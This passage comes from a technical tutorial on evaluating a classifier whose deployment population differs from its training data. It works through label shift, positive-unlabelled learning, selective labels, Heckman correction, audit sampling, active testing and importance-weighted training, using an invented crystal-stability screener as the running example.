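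Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 16,000 labelled non-hits. A stricter cut-off can reduce the error without more labelling. If it lowers recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%, the same 1,000 non-hits give a standard error of about 0.4 points, because there are fewer false hits to subtract.

With three or more outcomes, a screener may never predict one of them. A model that sorts crystals into stable, nearly stable and unstable might never predict "nearly stable", which leaves a row of zeros in the matrix. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's average probabilities instead of its final predictions, or merging outcomes it cannot separate. Merging "nearly stable" with "unstable" would still let the laboratory estimate the share of stable crystals.

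### When more than the outcome frequencies has changed

The calculation is very sensitive to the assumption that each outcome looks the same in both populations. Suppose the non-hits in the pool lie closer to the hull than those in the database, so that the screener selects 8% of them instead of 5%. With a true prevalence of 1%, it selects 8.8% of the pool. The formula attributes the extra selections to hits and gives a prevalence of 4.5% and a precision of 46%, when the true precision is 10%. A similar mismatch could easily arise with published failures, since chemists may write up only those that nearly succeeded or taught them something.

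An evaluator can check some consequences of label shift without new labels. If 30% of the hits and 60% of the non-hits in the database are intermetallics, then under label shift the share of intermetallics in any pool must lie between 30% and 60%, so a pool that is 80% intermetallics rules label shift out. Lipton and colleagues describe a more general check, which weights the labelled cases by outcome and uses a kernel to compare their inputs with the pool's. A poor match is evidence against label shift, but a good match does not prove it.

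They created the shifts in their experiments by changing the class frequencies in standard image datasets, so the results can't show how often real shifts pass such a check. Chen, Zaharia and Zou relaxed the assumption in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022). In their model, sparse joint shift, the outcome and a few of the features can change together, while the remaining features keep the same distribution among cases with the same outcome and the same values of those few. For example, chemists might publish most failed oxides but hardly any failed intermetallics. If the evaluator knows that material class is the only feature involved, they can apply the prevalence formula to oxides and intermetallics separately.

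When the evaluator does not know which features changed, Chen and colleagues' method searches for them. It looks for weights that make the inputs of the labelled data match those of the pool, and that depend only on the outcome and at most a set number of features. The researchers prove that the answer is unique if the unchanged features differ enough between outcomes. This condition rules out shifts in more than half of the features. On datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

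### When only successes are recorded

Many synthesis databases contain no failures, and a crystal missing from them may be untried. Treating untried crystals as failures teaches a model to reject anything new. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning instead divides the data into known successes and unknown cases.

A common version trains many models on provisional labels. *Bridging the Synthesizability Gap in Perovskites* (2025) describes the procedure for a family of crystals used in solar cells:

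1. Take all the known hits and an equal number of unlabelled cases, chosen at random.
2. Label those unlabelled cases as negatives for now, and train a classifier.
3. Repeat with other random draws, and combine the models' scores into a probability for each unlabelled case.

An unlabelled crystal that can be made will sometimes be wrongly labelled negative, but it can still score well in the rounds that leave it out of training.

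The reasoning behind PU learning shows where it can go wrong. Let s = 1 if a crystal is in the database and y = 1 if chemists could make it. Only makeable crystals can enter, so

P(s = 1 | x) = c(x) × P(y = 1 | x),

where c(x) is the chance that chemists have made and recorded a makeable crystal of kind x. If c(x) is the same for every kind, a model that predicts which crystals are in the database also ranks them correctly by how likely they are to be makeable. But chemists have favourites. Suppose half of all candidate oxides and half of all candidate intermetallics are makeable, and chemists have recorded 80% of the makeable oxides and 10% of the makeable intermetallics. The database then contains 40% of the oxides and 5% of the intermetallics. A model trained on it would rate oxides eight times as highly, although the two classes are equally makeable.

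Testing is even harder than training. *Bridging the Synthesizability Gap in Perovskites* acknowledges that recall is the only valid test measure, because nobody knows the true label of an unlabelled case. Recall alone is a weak test, since a model that accepts every case has a recall of 100%.

*SynCoTrain* (2024) trains two neural networks, ALIGNN and SchNet, which take turns learning from each other's labels. With their scores averaged, the method had a recall of 95–97% and classified 21% of the unlabelled crystals as synthesizable. The prevalence formula shows that these two numbers determine little, even if we take the recall as 96% and assume it also holds for makeable crystals that nobody has made yet.

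| Assumed false-positive rate | Makeable share of unlabelled crystals | Precision among accepted unlabelled crystals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 100% |
| 5% | 18% | 80% |
| 15% | 7% | 34% |
| 20% | 1% | 6% |

Every row fits the reported results, which don't include a false-positive rate because measuring one requires known failures. *SynCoTrain* offers some indirect evidence, since its method was less likely to accept crystals more than 1 electronvolt above the hull, which are very unlikely to be makeable. That is reassuring about the worst candidates but not about the many crystals close to the hull. In its last step, the method trains another model on labels it assigned itself, so agreement between the new model and those labels would not be evidence that the labels are chemically correct.

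### Outcomes seen only after a past decision

A laboratory's own archive may contain both successes and failures, but only for candidates that somebody chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) studies this situation, known as the **selective labels** problem. Lenders see repayments only from borrowers they approved, and hospitals see test results only for patients they tested.

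Suppose an archive lists 800 oxides and 200 intermetallics. Chemists ran calculations on 400 of the oxides and 20 of the intermetallics, choosing at random within each class. The screener is wrong on 5% of oxides and 30% of intermetallics, and the new pool is 40% oxides and 60% intermetallics. An evaluator has to correct for both the chemists' choices and the difference between the archive and the pool.

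| Correction | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2% |
| Chemists' choices only | 10% |
| Difference between archive and pool only | 10.8% |
| Both | 20% |

The quantity that Ulichney and Coston estimate is the expected loss in deployment, R(h; p_dep). Their method assumes that:

- among archive cases with the same recorded features, the choice of which to label is unrelated to the outcome;
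- the difference between the archive and the pool is a covariate shift;
- every kind of archive case had some chance of getting a label;
- no kind of case is more than some fixed number of times as common in the pool as in the archive.

Let e(x) be the chance that an archive case with input x got a label, w(x) the ratio of pool frequency to archive frequency, and g(x) the screener's average loss on labelled cases with input x. Under these assumptions,

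R(h; p_dep) = E_dep[ g(x) ] = E_archive[ w(x) × (s / e(x)) × ℓ ],

where s is 1 for labelled cases and 0 for the rest. An evaluator can therefore predict the loss for each pool case and average the predictions, or weight the labelled losses by w(x)/e(x). In the example, each labelled oxide gets a weight of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and each labelled intermetallic 3/0.1 = 30.

The estimator of Ulichney and Coston combines the two approaches. With n archive cases, labelled or not, and m pool cases z_j, it is

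R̂ = (1/m) Σ g(z_j) + (1/n) Σ [ w(x_i) s_i / e(x_i) ] × [ ℓ_i − g(x_i) ].

This is the formula of Lam and colleagues with an extra factor for the chance of getting a label. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust, because with enough data it gives the right answer if either the loss model or the weights are right. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of the two. Suppose the loss model gives intermetallics an error rate of 20% instead of 30%, and their weight is 24 instead of 30. The loss model alone gives 14% for the pool, and the plain weighted average gives 16.4%. The doubly robust estimate is

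14% + (20 × 24 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 18.8%,

which is only 1.2 points below the true 20%. (The self-normalised weighted average, at 18.6%, happens to be about as good here.)

Ulichney and Coston fit g, w and e on different cases from the ones they average over, so that overfitting in a flexible model doesn't hide its errors. They prove that ordinary confidence intervals are then valid in large samples if the errors in the fitted functions shrink faster than n^(−1/4). But a good formula can't make up for missing labels. Even with exact weights, the weighted estimate in the example has a standard error of about 6 points, because 20 intermetallics account for 60% of the weight.

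The combined weight w(x)/e(x) is proportional to how common an input is in the pool relative to the *labelled* archive cases. Under the same assumptions, an evaluator could therefore ignore the unlabelled archive cases and treat the problem as an ordinary covariate shift between the labelled cases and the pool. Splitting the weight into w(x) and 1/e(x) is most useful when the evaluator already knows one of them, for instance because the laboratory kept its written rule for choosing candidates.

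### The intensive-care experiment

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They trained a random forest on 1,095 patients from one hospital and used another 730 from the same hospital to estimate its error at other hospitals. One target hospital had younger patients and more African American patients, another had more white patients, and a third had older patients and more patients of unknown or "other" ethnicity.

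The 26 patient features were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. They also simulated which patients had labels, giving them to about 30% of the 730 patients (roughly 220). In successive versions of the experiment, they made older, higher-risk patients less and less likely to have labels. They ran each of the eight versions 20 times.

The doubly robust estimator had the smallest bias at all three target hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for the shift between hospitals overestimated the error at each one, and the overestimate grew as labelling depended more on age. An estimator that corrected only for selective labels was about right when the source and target were the same hospital, but biased when they differed.

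The advantage in total error, which also counts random variation, was less clear. The shift-only estimator did about as well at the hospital with younger patients, and the labels-only estimator did about as well at the one with more white patients. At the third hospital, the intervals were too wide to tell which estimator had the lowest error. The shift-only estimator was also weaker than it could have been, because its weights compared the target patients with all the source patients instead of only the labelled ones.

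In another test with real outcomes, the researchers predicted four abnormal laboratory results, such as a blood marker of heart strain above a set level within 24 hours of admission. Hospitals had these results only for patients whose clinicians ordered the test. At two hospitals, the unadjusted and labels-only estimates of the error for the heart marker were well below the doubly robust estimate. Because nobody knows the true error for untested patients, these results show that the choice of method affects the estimate, but they don't show which method is right.

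The assumption that selection depended only on recorded features is also doubtful. The model used demographics, admission details and the type of unit, while a clinician who orders a heart test has seen the patient. Ulichney and Coston note that their assumption can fail when testing depends on unmeasured severity. When they simulated a hidden variable that affected both labelling and outcomes, every estimator became more biased as the variable's influence grew. Their estimator and a purely weighted version performed best under mild to moderate violations.

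### Heckman's model for unrecorded judgement

Economists have a method for selection on unrecorded factors. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, developed it with data on women's work, where researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. The model has one equation for the outcome and one for selection:

y = xβ + ε

s* = zα + v, with the case recorded if s* > 0.

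To apply it to a stability screener, let y be a compound's true energy minus the predicted energy. Let x contain the features that might affect this error, and z the recorded features that influenced whether experts sent the compound for calculation. The experts' unrecorded hunches are part of v. If these hunches tend to be right, experts favour compounds whose energies are lower than the recorded data would suggest, so v and ε are negatively correlated.

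Among recorded compounds, the average error is then not xβ but

E[ y | x, z, recorded ] = xβ + E[ ε | v > −zα ].

Heckman's correction term comes from assuming that ε and v follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, where ε has standard deviation σ and v has standard deviation 1. Under that assumption, ε equals ρσv plus noise unrelated to v, so it is enough to find the average of v among recorded compounds. Write φ for the standard normal density, Φ for the corresponding cumulative probability and u for zα. The integral of vφ(v) from −u upwards is φ(u), and the probability of being recorded is Φ(u). The average of v is therefore λ(u) = φ(u)/Φ(u), known as the inverse Mills ratio, and

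E[ y | x, z, recorded ] = xβ + ρσ λ(zα).

Ordinary regression on the recorded cases leaves out the λ term, which is why Heckman called selection bias a specification error. Suppose σ is 0.1 electronvolts per atom and ρ is −0.5. The average recorded energy is then 0.01 too low for a kind of compound that experts sent for calculation 90% of the time, 0.04 too low at 50%, and 0.09 too low at 10%. A screener that looks unbiased on the recorded compounds in the 50% group would predict energies 0.04 too low on average across the whole group, enough to turn many compounds just above the hull into false hits.

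Selection of this kind can also make a predictor look worse than it is. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) describes research on the SAT, an American college admission test. Studies of students within a college found that SAT scores barely predicted who would graduate, but an analysis that also modelled how students got into college found that the scores were a strong predictor. Similarly, if experts send a low-scoring compound for calculation only when they notice something promising about it, the low-scoring compounds with recorded results will do unusually well, and the screener's scores will seem uninformative.

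The estimation has three steps:

1. Using all the candidates, recorded or not, fit a probit model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal distribution) to predict which ones the experts chose.
2. Calculate λ for each recorded case.
3. Regress y on x and λ using the recorded cases. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

The evaluator therefore needs a list of the candidates that experts rejected. A public database seldom includes one, but a laboratory may have kept its own. The standard errors need a special formula because λ is an estimate. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the screener was right, a related model called bivariate probit estimates both equations together.

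### What identifies the correction

If x and z contain the same variables, the regression can separate λ from the effects of x only because λ is curved. Winship and Mare point out that researchers can rarely justify the exact shape of the curve, and over much of its range it is nearly straight. Where the chance of selection runs from 31% to 69%, λ falls from 1.14 to 0.51 and stays within about 0.03 of a straight line. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the assumption of normality.

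A far better basis is a variable that affected selection but has no other connection with the outcome. In materials data, it could be a candidate's place in a randomly ordered queue, if the computing budget ran out before every candidate was processed. It could also be the chemist who reviewed the candidate, if the laboratory assigned candidates to reviewers arbitrarily and some reviewers were stricter than others. The popularity of an amine is less certain, because Jia and colleagues' experiment was too small to rule out a moderate link between popularity and success.

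Cell size would be a poor choice because, although it affects whether anyone runs a DFT calculation, large cells may also differ in stability or be harder for the screener. An evaluator can use the probit model to check whether a variable influenced selection, but must rely mostly on argument to decide whether it affects the outcome in some other way, because the outcomes of the rejected candidates are missing.

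Winship and Mare review evidence that, in a simpler, one-equation version of the problem, wrongly assuming normal errors did little harm when 75% of the cases were complete, but caused substantial bias in almost every situation when fewer than half were. Materials databases cover a tiny fraction of the plausible compounds, well below half, so they are in the range where the normality assumption matters most.

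In one demanding practical test of the method, in the 1980s, LaLonde and a colleague compared estimates of how job training affected wages with the results of randomised experiments. Heckman-type corrections came closer to the experimental results than ordinary regression did, but they were often still far off and varied with the choice of variables in the selection equation. The samples were small, so the evidence is not decisive. Winship and Mare recommend stating the assumptions and presenting results from several methods. A laboratory without a convincing selection variable could report the Heckman estimate beside the range from a sensitivity analysis, and should be reluctant to act on a conclusion that holds only if a normal distribution is assumed.

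## Labelling a sample of deployment cases

No correction is safe without a convincing explanation of why some cases have labels and others don't. A laboratory can provide that explanation by drawing candidates at random from its own pool and testing them. In a **probability sample**, every candidate in the pool has a known chance, above zero, of being selected. The evaluator's random numbers alone determine the selection, so an expert's hunch cannot affect it. The labels come from the deployment population, so the evaluator no longer has to assume covariate shift, label shift or anything else about how the pool differs from the old database.

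The chances need not be equal. Let e_i be the chance that candidate i enters the sample, and let y_i be 1 if it is a hit and 0 if not. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the number of hits in the pool is

T̂ = Σ y_i / e_i, summed over the sampled candidates.

Candidate i contributes y_i / e_i with probability e_i and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is y_i and the estimate is unbiased. The same weighting works for errors or losses.

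The evaluator's sampling plan sets these weights, so unlike importance weights estimated from inputs, they are correct no matter which features are missing from the file.

### A screening audit

Suppose a screener flags 1,000 of 100,000 candidates, and the laboratory can afford 1,000 tests. It draws 200 of the flagged candidates and 800 of the others at random. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
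|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Tested | 200 | 800 |
| Hits found | 60 | 4 |
| Candidates represented by each test | 5 | 123.75 |
| Estimated hits | 300 | 495 |

The estimated precision is 300 / 1,000 = 30%, and the estimated recall is 300 / 795, or about 38%. If the laboratory had tested all 1,000 flagged candidates and no others, it would know the precision exactly but almost nothing about recall. With 300 flagged hits and between 0 and 99,000 hits among the unflagged candidates, recall could be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%.

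The 38% is much less certain than the 30%. Each of the four missed hits stands for about 124 candidates, so finding five instead of four would have lowered the estimated recall to 33%, and finding three would have raised it to 45%. Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and need to know how much they missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the approximate variance. For A estimated flagged hits and B estimated missed hits, it is

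Var(recall) = [ B² Var(A) + A² Var(B) ] / (A + B)⁴.

The standard error is 29 for the flagged hits and 246 for the missed ones. Recall therefore has a standard error of 11.9 percentage points, and 96% of its variance comes from the missed hits.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 14% to 61%, but such intervals are unreliable when the sample contains only a few missed hits. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one real search with an estimated recall of 78%, the upper limit was 107%. He recommends a simulation instead:

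1. Draw a plausible number of hits for the flagged group from a beta-binomial distribution, which describes the possible totals given the number of tests and the hits found. Set both of its prior parameters to 0.5.
2. Do the same for the unflagged group, and calculate recall from the two totals.
3. Repeat 40,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

For the audit, this gives about 170 to 1,170 missed hits and a recall of roughly 20% to 64%. Knowing the exact number of flagged hits would hardly change the recall interval, but if the laboratory knew there were exactly 495 missed hits, the interval would shrink to about 33% to 42%.

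Webber found that using 20% of the tests on flagged cases and 80% on the others gave close to the shortest interval for recall in a range of conditions, though it makes the estimate of precision worse. The audit already uses that split. Moving another 100 tests to the unflagged group would reduce the standard error only from 11.9 to 11.5 points.

### Finding no failures

If none of the 800 unflagged cases tested had been a hit, the estimated recall would have been 100%. A smaller sample can easily give this result by luck. If only 100 unflagged cases from the same pool were tested, the chance of finding no hits would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to test fewer cases.

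The **rule of three** gives a better answer, a 95% upper limit on the rate. If the true rate of hits is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n. If tests of 800 unflagged cases find no hits, the limit is 0.375%, or about 371 missed hits, so recall could still be as low as 45%. With no hits in 100 tests, recall could be as low as 9%.

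The rule requires independent random draws from the population of interest. Three hundred near-identical crystals from ten families are much weaker evidence than 300 crystals drawn separately from the pool. Establishing that something is rare also takes many tests, with a limit of one in 10,000 requiring about 30,000 tests without a failure.

### What random sampling does not fix

**Missing labels** reintroduce the selection problem. Suppose the calculation fails to converge for 8 of the 800 unflagged candidates. If all eight were hits, the estimated number of missed hits would rise from 495 to 1,485, and estimated recall would fall to 17%. An evaluator should report that range or spend extra effort on labelling the eight, rather than replace them with easier candidates.

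Label errors matter most where hits are rare. A test that wrongly reports 0.25% of non-hits as hits would produce about two false hits among the 800 unflagged candidates. If two of the four missed hits were false, the corrected recall estimate would be 55%. Retesting those four by an independent method is the cheapest way to improve the estimate. A test that overlooks some real hits does less harm to the recall estimate. If it overlooks 10% of them among both flagged and unflagged candidates, the recall estimate stays the same and the true precision is 33%.

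**Later change** can make a good audit out of date. The sample represents the pool on the day it was drawn, and its labels use that day's definition of a hit. If the laboratory changes its crystal generator, or new competing compounds enter the convex hull, applying the old labels to the new population again requires an assumption about how the two are related. Testing a few random candidates from every batch, including unflagged ones, gives the laboratory a chance to notice such changes.

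### Choosing which cases to test

A sample of 1,000 candidates drawn completely at random would have contained about ten flagged candidates and eight hits, and the standard error for recall would have been about 17 points. Stratification, which means dividing the pool into groups and sampling each separately, reduced the standard error to 11.9 points.

The laboratory can divide the unflagged group further by the screener's score. Suppose the 9,000 candidates just below the cut-off contain 405 hits (4.5%) and the remaining 90,000 contain 90 (0.1%). The best split of the tests, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group a number proportional to

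N_g × √( p_g (1 − p_g) ),

where N_g is the size of the group and p_g its share of hits. Here this means about 320 tests near the cut-off and 480 further down. The standard error for the missed hits falls from 246 to 165, and the one for recall from 11.9 to 8.2 points.

The laboratory has to guess p_g in advance, but a bad guess does not bias the result. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes the same design for estimating how many rule-breaking comments a platform fails to remove. It explains that a poor classifier makes the groups less useful but can't introduce bias, because people still label a random sample from each group.

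The standard error makes this design look slightly better than it is. The 480 tests in the bottom group will find no hits about 62% of the time, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 560 missed hits in that group. A laboratory should be reluctant to cut tests in a very large group just because it expects to find no hits there.

**Active testing** takes this idea down to individual cases. After each label, the evaluator gives every untested case a new chance of being next, with higher chances where a label should be most informative. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that the ordinary average of these labels is biased, because the cases about which a model is least certain tend to be harder than average. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual correction, the levelled unbiased risk estimator:

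R̂ = (1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m, with v_m = 1 + [ (N − M) / (N − m) ] × [ 1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1 ].

Here N is the size of the pool, M the number of labels, ℓ_m the loss on the m-th case tested and q_m the probability of choosing that case at that step. When M is much smaller than N, v_m is close to 1 / (N q_m), so a case that is five times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling gets about a fifth of the weight.

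For example, suppose a screener is unsure about 10% of the pool and wrong on 30% of those cases, and wrong on 2% of the rest. Its true error rate is 4.8%. If half of the labels go to the unsure cases, the ordinary average is 16%. The unsure cases should have a weight of 0.2 and the others 1.8, which gives

0.5 × 0.2 × 30% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 2% = 4.8%.

Confident mistakes can distort the estimate. A case that the evaluator was very unlikely to choose gets a very large weight if it is chosen, so the estimate jumps if the system got that case wrong. Giving every case a minimum chance of being chosen limits the distortion. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports results close to the theoretical optimum with a method that needs no extra training.

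### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Predictions can also help after the laboratory has chosen its cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average from n labelled cases and a much larger number N of unlabelled ones. Let f(x) be a model's prediction of y. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(z_j) − (1/n) Σ [ f(x_i) − y_i ],

where the z_j are the unlabelled inputs. The second sum, which they call the rectifier, removes the predictions' average bias. The formula is that of Lam and colleagues with outcomes in place of losses and every weight equal to 1, and Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to the "difference estimator" of survey statistics. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, with

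SE = √( Var(f − y) / n + Var(f) / N ).

Suppose a laboratory wants the average energy of 100,000 candidates and runs DFT on 400 of them. The energies and a fast model's predictions both have a standard deviation of 0.30 electronvolts per atom, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. Using the 400 labels alone gives a standard error of 0.015, while combining them with the model's predictions gives 0.005. Matching that with labels alone would take about 3,500 DFT calculations.

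The method doesn't require the model to be accurate, but the labelled and unlabelled cases must be independent draws from the same population, and the model must have been trained on other data. A laboratory can't use old database labels in the rectifier unless it assumes that the database resembles the pool.

Inaccurate predictions can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. If the model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error would be 0.020, and the laboratory would do better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the predictions by a number λ, chosen using the data. The estimate uses only the labels when λ = 0 and is the same as the original method's when λ = 1.

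Predictions of rare hits don't help much either. For the 99,000 unflagged candidates, suppose a model predicts only the true hit rate in each group, 4.5% near the cut-off and 0.1% further down. Using these rates as predictions would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of missed hits from 246 to about 242. Using them to decide which candidates to test reduced it to 165. When hits are rare, a laboratory should therefore use its predictions to choose the sample.

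### Why performance dropped

Labels from deployment can also show why a screener does worse there. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop between a change in the mix of inputs and a change in the relation between input and outcome. The relation can be compared only for inputs that occur in both populations, so they make the comparison on a shared distribution

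s(x) ∝ p_test(x) p_dep(x) / [ p_test(x) + p_dep(x) ],

which is high only where both populations have many cases. To estimate it, the evaluator trains a domain classifier on equal numbers from each population. Each test case then gets a weight equal to its probability of having come from deployment, and each deployment case a weight equal to its probability of having come from the test sample. These weights can't exceed 1 before normalisation, so they avoid the huge values that ordinary importance weights can reach.

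The stability screener was right on 95% of oxides and 70% of intermetallics in a test sample that was 90% oxides. If a random sample from the pool, which is 40% oxides, shows that the screener is still right on 95% of oxides but on only 55% of intermetallics, its accuracy has fallen from 92.5% to 71%. The shared distribution is 76% oxides and 24% intermetallics.

| Change | Accuracy | Drop in points | Likely remedy |
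|---|---|---|---|
| From the test mix to the shared mix | 92.5% to 89.1% | 3.4 | Reweight the existing data |
| From test accuracies to deployment accuracies, in the shared mix | 89.1% to 85.5% | 3.5 | Record a missing feature, or collect new labels |
| From the shared mix to the deployment mix | 85.5% to 71% | 14.5 | Collect cases that were rare in the test data |

By this reckoning, the changed relation accounts for only about a sixth of the drop. But the last row uses the deployment accuracies, so part of the screener's new difficulty with intermetallics counts there as a change of mix. Reweighting the test sample to the full deployment mix gives an accuracy of 80%, which would attribute 12.5 points of the drop to the mix and 9 to the relation. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on the exact formula for the shared distribution, and acknowledge that the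 division of the input change into two parts is somewhat arbitrary. The percentages are best used as a guide to what to investigate. With 100 labelled intermetallics from each population, the 15-point difference in accuracy also has a standard error of 6.8 points.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data with shifts they had created, so they knew the cause. They withheld education from a model that predicted employment, and it was right 70% of the time in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, and a new model that included education was right on 70% of Maryland cases. When they instead trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, the method attributed most of the drop to inputs that were rare or absent in training.

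*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) extends such divisions to individual variables and estimates their uncertainty. Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

### How often the relation changes

Much research on distribution shift focuses on changes in the inputs. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the method of Cai and colleagues to check whether this focus matches real changes in tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded features. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses US census and traffic data, mostly with models trained in one place and used in another. The table gives six of its examples.

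| Task and change | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

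In 87% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy dropped by more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for over half of the drop. (The paper's introduction says the drop was "primarily" due to it in 80% of pairs.) These pairs include only large drops, so they don't show how common changed relations are when a model's accuracy drops little or not at all.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the main cause, and one of their experiments supports this. When they added a census variable for how well people speak English, the drop in the income model's accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which studies 7,650 shifts between places in census data, gives the same explanation. It adds that labels from the original population may reveal little about the new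 one.

Whether a relation has changed therefore depends on what the file records. The stability screener's trouble with intermetallics of three or more elements would count as a changed relation if the file lists only the material class, and as a changed mix if it also lists the number of elements. Liu and colleagues expect fewer changed relations with images because an image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. A stability model is similar if it receives a full crystal structure and its labels come from a fixed hull. A model that predicts measured properties from formulas alone is more like the census models, so its developers have more reason to pay for labels from deployment.

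## Reweighting or enlarging the training data

Suppose an audit confirms that the invented stability screener is right on only 55% of the laboratory's intermetallics. Its developers can retrain it with more weight on the intermetallics they already have, or label new ones. Reweighting needs no new labels, but a weight of 6 makes 100 intermetallics count as 600 without giving the model any new compounds to learn from.

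### When weighted training helps

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average loss on the training cases. Weighted training minimises

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(h(x_i), y_i),

where w(x) is now how much more common an input is in deployment than in the training data. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, trace the basic result to Shimodaira's work in 2000. Weighting matters when the model is misspecified, which means that no choice of its parameters gives the true relation.

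For example, suppose a property equals the square of a feature x, and the developers fit a straight line to it. In the training data, x is 0 in 45% of cases, 1 in 45% and 2 in 10%. In the pool, those shares are 10%, 45% and 45%. Dividing each pool share by the matching training share gives weights of 0.22, 1 and 4.5.

| Weights used in training | Mean squared error in the pool | Effective size of 1,000 training cases |
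|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 1,000 |
| Square root of w | 0.25 | 764 |
| w | 0.19 | 400 |

At x = 2, the true value is 4. The unweighted line predicts 3.05 and the weighted line predicts 3.79. The weighted line is worse at x = 0, but few cases in the pool have x near 0. The middle row shows a compromise, which Kimura and Hino also credit to Shimodaira, where each weight is raised to a power between 0 and 1. This adds some bias but makes the fit more stable, and here it keeps most of the benefit of weighting.

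If the developers fitted a quadratic curve instead, they would recover the true relation with or without weights. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, no method beats ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. (Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable.) Its excess loss in deployment shrinks roughly in proportion to

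Tr( I_dep I_train⁻¹ ) / n,

where the two matrices measure how much information a typical case from each population gives about the parameters. Suppose the true relation is a straight line plus noise with variance σ², and the inputs are distributed as before. The fitted line's average squared error in the pool is then about 3.1σ²/n without weights and 4.7σ²/n with them. Weighting has made the error half as large again and corrected nothing.

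A flexible model can still be misspecified, and so may still need weights. For example, a model restricted to smooth functions is misspecified if the property jumps at some composition. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. They proved that without weights it approaches the best approximation for the training population, and with correct weights it approaches the best one for deployment. The two approximations are the same if the model can express the true relation. Gogolashvili and colleagues also found that clipping the weights can speed up learning if the developer chooses the limit well.

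Developers won't know how misspecified their model is, so they should train it both ways and compare the results, using importance-weighted cross-validation or labelled cases from the pool. If they use the audit sample for this, they will need a fresh one for the final test.

### Deep networks that stopped responding to weights

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, reported that weights may make little difference to a deep network. They weighted one class more heavily than another, by ratios of up to 256 to 1, across several datasets and network designs. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it faded, and for most ratios the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts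 of the network during training, did not. The influence of a weight therefore depended on a regularisation setting that has nothing to do with the training and deployment populations.

Once a network fits all its training cases, their losses are close to zero, and multiplying them by six leaves them close to zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this theoretically using the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training cases. Gradient descent tends towards a boundary with a wide margin, whatever the weights. But Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that Xu and colleagues also proved a bound on the error of weighted networks, which suggests weighting can still be useful. They reconcile the findings by noting that a very large network is closer to being well specified, so it needs weights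 less.

Evaluators can still use weights, because they apply them to a finished model's losses on cases it did not train on, and no further training can shrink those losses to zero.

### Simulated bias in chemical data

Liu and Kashima (2020), in *Chemical Property Prediction Under Experimental Biases*, tested weighted training on molecules. They biased the data themselves because nobody knows exactly how published datasets became biased. Their main dataset was QM9, which has 134,000 small organic molecules and 12 calculated properties. They also used one property each from ZINC, ESOL and FreeSolv.

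They set aside a random 10% of each dataset for testing, then drew a biased training set from the rest. In separate versions of the experiment, a molecule was more likely to enter the training set if it had:

- few atoms;
- a small share of single bonds;
- a large gap between its highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals, often a sign of stability (QM9 only);
- a high value of the property that the model had to predict.

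The average chance of selection was about 10%, and the sampling was repeated 30 times. Input weights normally can't correct for selection on the outcome. In QM9, however, a molecule's structure essentially determines its calculated properties, so favouring high values also selects on the inputs.

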